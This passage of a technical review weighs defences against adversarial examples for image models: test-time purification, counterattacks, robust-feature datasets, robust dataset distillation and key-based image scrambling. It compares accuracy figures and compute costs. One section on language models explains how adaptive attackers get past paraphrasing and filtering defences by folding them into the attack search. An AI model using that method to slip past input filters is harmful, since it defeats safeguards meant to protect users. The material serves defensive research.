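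Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* computes its attacks on plain CLIP, then feeds the altered images to the defended system, and describes this as the common practice for test-time defences of vision-language models. The argument for it is that attackers can download CLIP but can't see what a company has put around it. That is reasonable for attacks produced in bulk against CLIP, but not once a defence is popular, and several of these methods have public code that attackers could study.

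DiffPure's accuracy fell from 89.6% when the attacker ignored the purifier to 42.8% when the attacker used exact gradients through it. Attacks computed on plain CLIP also ignore the defence, so those tests are comparable to DiffPure's 89.6% test. The CLIP defences may lose more or less accuracy than DiffPure when the attacker accounts for them. Malik and colleagues also report that existing test-time defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger.

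An attacker who knows about TTC would run the counterattack inside every attack step and look for a change to the image that still causes a wrong answer after the counterattack. This requires gradients through the counterattack, which consists of gradient steps. Because the counterattack changes the image only slightly, treating it as the identity function when computing gradients (BPDA) might work well enough. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes an improved version of TTC, acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them. *ATAC* reports some robustness to adaptive attacks, and more than other test-time defences have.

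*CLIPure* (2025) claims by far the highest robustness against an attacker who knows the defence. It purifies the image's CLIP feature vector, which contains far fewer numbers than the image itself. Without training on attacks, it reports 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, both under AutoAttack, which it describes as the strongest adaptive attack.

These figures are hard to believe. The CIFAR-10 result is 17 points above the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard. It is also slightly above the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, though that ceiling isn't exact because their attack targeted a different model. The ImageNet result would beat even AdvXL's billion-parameter network. Purification is an iterative process here too, and AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of iterative defences before. Until someone repeats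 the test with PGD and verified exact gradients, it is safest to assume that the attack failed.

### When inference costs more than training

A defence at inference saves the one-off cost of adversarial training but adds a cost to every query. If the training takes T seconds of GPU time and the defence adds q seconds per image, the defence becomes the more expensive choice after

$$n=\frac{T}{q}$$

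images. For T, a convenient figure is the ten hours on one A100 that Waseda and colleagues needed to adversarially tune CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. Nie and colleagues report 17.14 seconds for DiffPure on one ImageNet image with a V100, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. The smoothing rows use the more favourable reading of the time that Carlini and colleagues give.

| Defence at inference | Extra time per image | Images until it has used ten GPU-hours |
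|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing, 10,000 copies with certificate | 8 minutes | 77 |
| DiffPure | 17 seconds | 2,100 |
| Denoised smoothing, 10 copies without certificate | 0.5 seconds | 77,000 |

At 100 images a day, DiffPure would overtake the short adversarial fine-tune in total GPU time in three weeks. The V100 is older than the A100, and purifying images in batches would be more efficient, so the real number of images needed could be several times higher. A busy service would still reach it quickly. The 17-second delay is also too long for most live uses, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge.

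Purification looks better for larger classifiers, because the diffusion model needs the same compute while adversarial training needs more. Waseda and colleagues needed six days on four GPUs for ViT-L/14, which raises the threshold from 2,100 images to about 121,000. Schlarmann and colleagues put a short fine-tune at about 0.2% of CLIP's original training compute, whereas ten-step attacks throughout pretraining would add 6.7 times that compute. The ViT-B/16 threshold would therefore be about seven million images if purification were compared with adversarial pretraining from scratch.

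TTC needs far less compute. We estimate that TTC with two counterattack steps adds the equivalent of five forward passes per image. Two epochs of adversarial tuning on ImageNet with ten attack steps take about 58 million forward passes, so TTC would use less total compute for about the first 12 million images.

These comparisons treat the two options as equally robust, which favours the defences at inference. For a user who expects informed attackers and more than a few thousand images, downloading an encoder that someone else has already tuned gives more robustness for less compute. Purification makes more sense for someone who can't change the model, has few images to process and already has a suitable diffusion model.

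### Cleaning the inputs of language models

Developers of language models also try to clean inputs before the model reads them. A second model can paraphrase the prompt, which tends to break attacks that depend on an exact string of odd tokens, and a filter can reject text that looks improbable or that a classifier judges harmful. These measures need no adversarial training of the main model, and they often work well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Adaptive attackers can usually get around them by including the paraphraser or the filter in their search, so that they find fluent text that passes the filter and still works when reworded. Randomness in the paraphrase slows the search, but as with image purifiers, an attacker who can try again needs only one success. Text also has no natural equivalent of a small pixel change, so randomised smoothing can offer only limited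 certificates, such as ones that hold up to a fixed number of altered tokens. Paraphrasing can also remove details that an honest user needed. Input cleaning therefore mainly makes attacks require more effort, and its measured success rate means little unless the testers knew how it worked and had time to adapt their attacks.

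## Can robustness be built into the fine-tuning data?

A developer can also alter the training images once, without changing the training or inference procedure. Anyone who trains on the altered images should then get a robust model without generating attacks. Experiments somewhat support this idea, but the resulting models resist only small attacks, and making the images has itself mostly required adversarial training or generating attacks.

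### Keeping only the robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the observation that ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the label. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image to make it as low as possible:

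$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

The shape of a horse is probably a robust feature. A faint texture may predict "horse" just as well, but an attacker can reverse it within the perturbation budget.

To remove the non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with seven-step attacks and a Euclidean budget of 0.5. They then used this network to rebuild every training image. For a picture of a horse, they picked another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its features in the robust network were close to the horse's:

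$$x_r=\arg\min_{z}\ \|g(z)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here g is the robust network without its last layer. The new image $x_r$ gets the label "horse". Anything that the robust network ignores still comes from the truck, but it doesn't help to predict the label because the starting image was chosen at random. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with ordinary training and attacked it on the original test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

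| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from random images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from random noise | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The last row is a control, which shows that the robustness comes from the robust network's features, not from the rebuilding itself. But the new networks are much less robust than the one that supplied those features, and they also have lower clean accuracy. The budgets are also small, since a Euclidean budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255.

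The data also take a lot of compute to make. Counted the same way as attack steps, 1,000 gradient steps on an image take as much compute as about 670 ordinary training updates, or 118 updates of seven-step adversarial training. Rebuilding the dataset takes about as much compute as 118 epochs of adversarial training, on top of training the robust network. Starting from noise took 10,000 steps, so it needed ten times as much. Someone who wants one robust CIFAR-10 classifier would do better to use the adversarially trained network, which has to be trained first anyway. The rebuilt data could save compute only if many people trained many models on them.

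### How much of the robustness is real?

Ilyas and colleagues tested their network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a second loss function, and its accuracy never fell by more than two points. However, both attacks follow gradients, so they could miss errors if the training data had caused gradient masking.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that data can do this. They optimised a training set directly for robustness, which is normally very hard because every change to an image would require retraining the network to see its effect. They avoided this with kernel regression, which approximates a very wide neural network and gives the trained model's prediction as a formula:

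$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X)^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}Y$$

X and Y are the training images and labels, and K measures the similarity between images. The developer attacks a batch of other images with PGD, then uses the gradient of the resulting loss to update X and Y. A kernel classifier trained on 5,000 optimised images of handwritten digits had an accuracy of 96.3% on clean images and 76.6% under PGD.

But the models trained on these images had vanishing gradients and did badly under adaptive and gradient-free attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues then found that models trained on the rebuilt dataset of Ilyas and colleagues had the same problem and failed under such attacks once the budget was large enough. Nothing in these models' architecture blocks gradients, so the masking must have come from the data.

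A year later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a network trained on rebuilt images kept about 19% accuracy. When each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, it kept 14.4% against 1,000-step PGD and 12.4% against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues conclude that the dataset gives a false sense of robustness. That seems too strong for the 0.5 budget. The 19% is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, and an ordinary network keeps no accuracy at that budget. Gradient masking alone probably doesn't explain the 19% either, because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. The lower accuracy at 4/255 comes mostly from the larger budget, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 0.87.

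Part of the disagreement comes from augmentation, the random flips and crops that developers usually apply in training. Li and colleagues point out that Tsilivis and colleagues used none. In Li and colleagues' tests, leaving out augmentation lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 4.3% at 4/255 and from 19.5% to 8.2% at the Euclidean budget. So the rebuilt images make a network somewhat more robust, but far less than adversarial training does.

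### The same features under other training methods

Ilyas and colleagues also made a dataset that contains the opposite signal. They changed each image slightly until a standard network classified it as a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", which would look wrong to any person. A network trained on these images still had 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, which is good evidence that the changes contain patterns that predict real classes.

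Li and colleagues asked whether these patterns are useful beyond supervised training. They made datasets of robust and non-robust features, trained encoders on them with several methods, and added a linear probe to each encoder. They then compared each probe's accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive training kept 78% of that original accuracy with robust features but only 7% with non-robust ones. Supervised training kept 88% and 65%, respectively. Masked-image training and diffusion models also did much worse with non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, the lowest share that any method kept was 79% with robust features and 31% with non-robust ones.

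Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one training method. Features taken from a contrastive encoder gave 60% accuracy with contrastive training and 19% with supervised training, which fits this description. But an attacker can still use a shortcut against a deployed supervised classifier, even if it works only in supervised training.

The robust features didn't make self-supervised encoders robust, which is the more important finding for people who want robust foundation models. After contrastive training on a robust dataset made with a supervised network, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.2%. Masked-image training did slightly better but still gave no useful robustness. When the dataset was made with an adversarially trained contrastive encoder instead, accuracy was still only 1.2% for the worst of the four training methods.

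Some vulnerability may not come from the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such bugs could exist. Removing features from the training images can't be expected to fix these bugs.

All these networks were trained from scratch, so they learned all their features from the altered images, whereas a foundation model already has features before fine-tuning. If the user trains only the last layer on a standard backbone, altered data will probably add very little robustness, because Hua and colleagues got less than 2% robust accuracy even when they computed fresh attacks against that layer throughout training. Full fine-tuning gives the data more influence, but its effect on robustness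 would need to be tested separately.

### Small synthetic datasets

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, chosen so that a network trained on them does nearly as well as one trained on all the data. Since the developer already optimises these images, several groups have tried to optimise them so that the trained network is also robust.

*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) treats this as three nested problems: find the attack that most harms a network, train the network on a dataset, and choose the dataset so that the trained network resists the attack. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) records how a network's weights change during adversarial training, then searches for synthetic images that make ordinary training follow a similar path. The user can train normally on these images, but the developer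 has to do adversarial training first to create them.

GUARD, from *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024), penalises curvature in the loss, because reducing curvature lowers the upper bound on the loss under attack. According to the survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), this adds little computation.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce the newest of these methods, C²R, in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*. It attacks the synthetic images during distillation and concentrates on those that the attack pushes closest to misclassification or causes the model to misclassify. Its adversarial contrastive loss uses labels, so images of the same class also count as related. C²R reuses earlier attacks to save compute, which makes it 1.4 times as fast as it is with ordinary multi-step PGD.

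The table gives a small convolutional network's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under PGD attack. D⁴M is an ordinary distillation method, and ROME is an earlier robust one.

| Method | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 48.2 / 20.1 | 69.8 / 23.1 |
| ROME | 47.9 / 24.0 | 60.2 / 20.9 |
| C²R | 48.3 / 29.1 | 64.7 / 27.0 |

C²R is the most robust of the three, but at 50 images it leads the ordinary method by only four points, and its clean accuracy is five points lower. The attack budget is also only 2/255, whereas Fan and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 49.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. On datasets with more classes, C²R's robust accuracy at 50 images per class drops to 12.6% (CIFAR-100) and 4.9% (Tiny-ImageNet).

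*DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark for distilled datasets, reports that models trained on distilled data are more robust than models trained on the original data, and that smaller distilled sets give more robustness. These findings depend a lot on the measure. One measure the benchmark uses is the share of clean accuracy lost under attack, which favors inaccurate models, as it did in the comparison of self-supervised backbones. With one image per class, a distillation method called SRe²L gave 13.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing, and 7.2% under PGD, a loss of 47%. With 50 images per class, it gave 63.3% and 16.1%, a loss of 75%.

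### Scrambling images with a secret key

Another defence changes both the training and the test images in a way the attacker doesn't know. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, divide each image into square blocks and use a secret key to reorder the values inside each block, using the same order for every block. They fine-tune a pretrained ViT-B/16 on the scrambled images, without adversarial training, and scramble each new image the same way before classifying it.

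They assume the attacker knows the method, the architecture, the public pretrained model and the training data, but not the key. Such an attacker can compute attacks on the pretrained model or on a substitute model fine-tuned with a guessed key. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Fine-tuning | Block width in pixels | Clean | Attack on the pretrained model | Attack with a guessed key |
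|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Full | 16 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 7.6 |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 0.7 |

An undefended ViT has 85.1% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The fully fine-tuned models look far better than the leaderboard's best ordinary-sized network, which scores 59.68%, but MaungMaung and colleagues call the comparison unfair because adversarially trained models have no secret key. A key can arrange the 48 values in a block four pixels wide in about 10⁶¹ ways, too many to guess, but the LoRA results show that an attacker may not need the right key. Attacks computed with a wrong key fooled almost every LoRA model with large blocks. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully adapt the first layer to the scrambling.

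Scrambling doesn't remove the weakness from the images. A ViT-B/16 starts by multiplying the 768 values in each 16 × 16 patch by a matrix. Blocks 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide fit exactly inside these patches, so reordering the matrix's columns would undo the scrambling. The resulting model would give the same answers as the undefended one and fail under the same attacks. The fully fine-tuned models evidently have different weaknesses from the public model, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that.

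If the key leaks, an attacker can fine-tune a much closer substitute. If the fine-tuned weights leak too, the attacker can run ordinary PGD, because reordering pixels neither hides the gradient nor changes the size of a per-pixel attack. MaungMaung and colleagues don't report this test. Since the model wasn't trained on attacks, it is safest to assume it would do about as badly as an undefended ViT.

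They propose giving every device its own key, so that breaking into one phone doesn't expose the others. Full fine-tuning took 15 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 60 GPU-hours for each key. Waseda and colleagues adversarially tuned an encoder of the same size in a sixth of the GPU-hours, and any number of users can share that encoder. An attacker with one of the phones could also try many slightly different images and observe the model's outputs, as Square Attack does, without knowing the key or the weights. The tests ran AutoAttack only on substitute models, so they don't cover this kind of attack.

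### Why ordinary augmentation isn't enough

Training a model on randomly blurred or noisy images helps it handle blur and noise. Ilyas and colleagues mention that training on a version of ImageNet without texture information also improved accuracy on some corrupted images. But random changes rarely resemble the worst change an attacker can find.

A linear score $w\cdot x$ shows how much more an attack can change a model's output than random noise of the same size. If every pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. An attacker chooses each direction so that all the effects add up, which changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If all n weights are equally large, the attacker's change is $\sqrt{n}$ times the random one, or about 55 times for a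 CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for an ImageNet image. Real networks aren't linear, but this explains how a model can cope well with visible noise and still fail under a much smaller attack.

Li and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised network on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.0%. Augmentation did help on the rebuilt images, but an adversarially trained network had already put robustness into that data.
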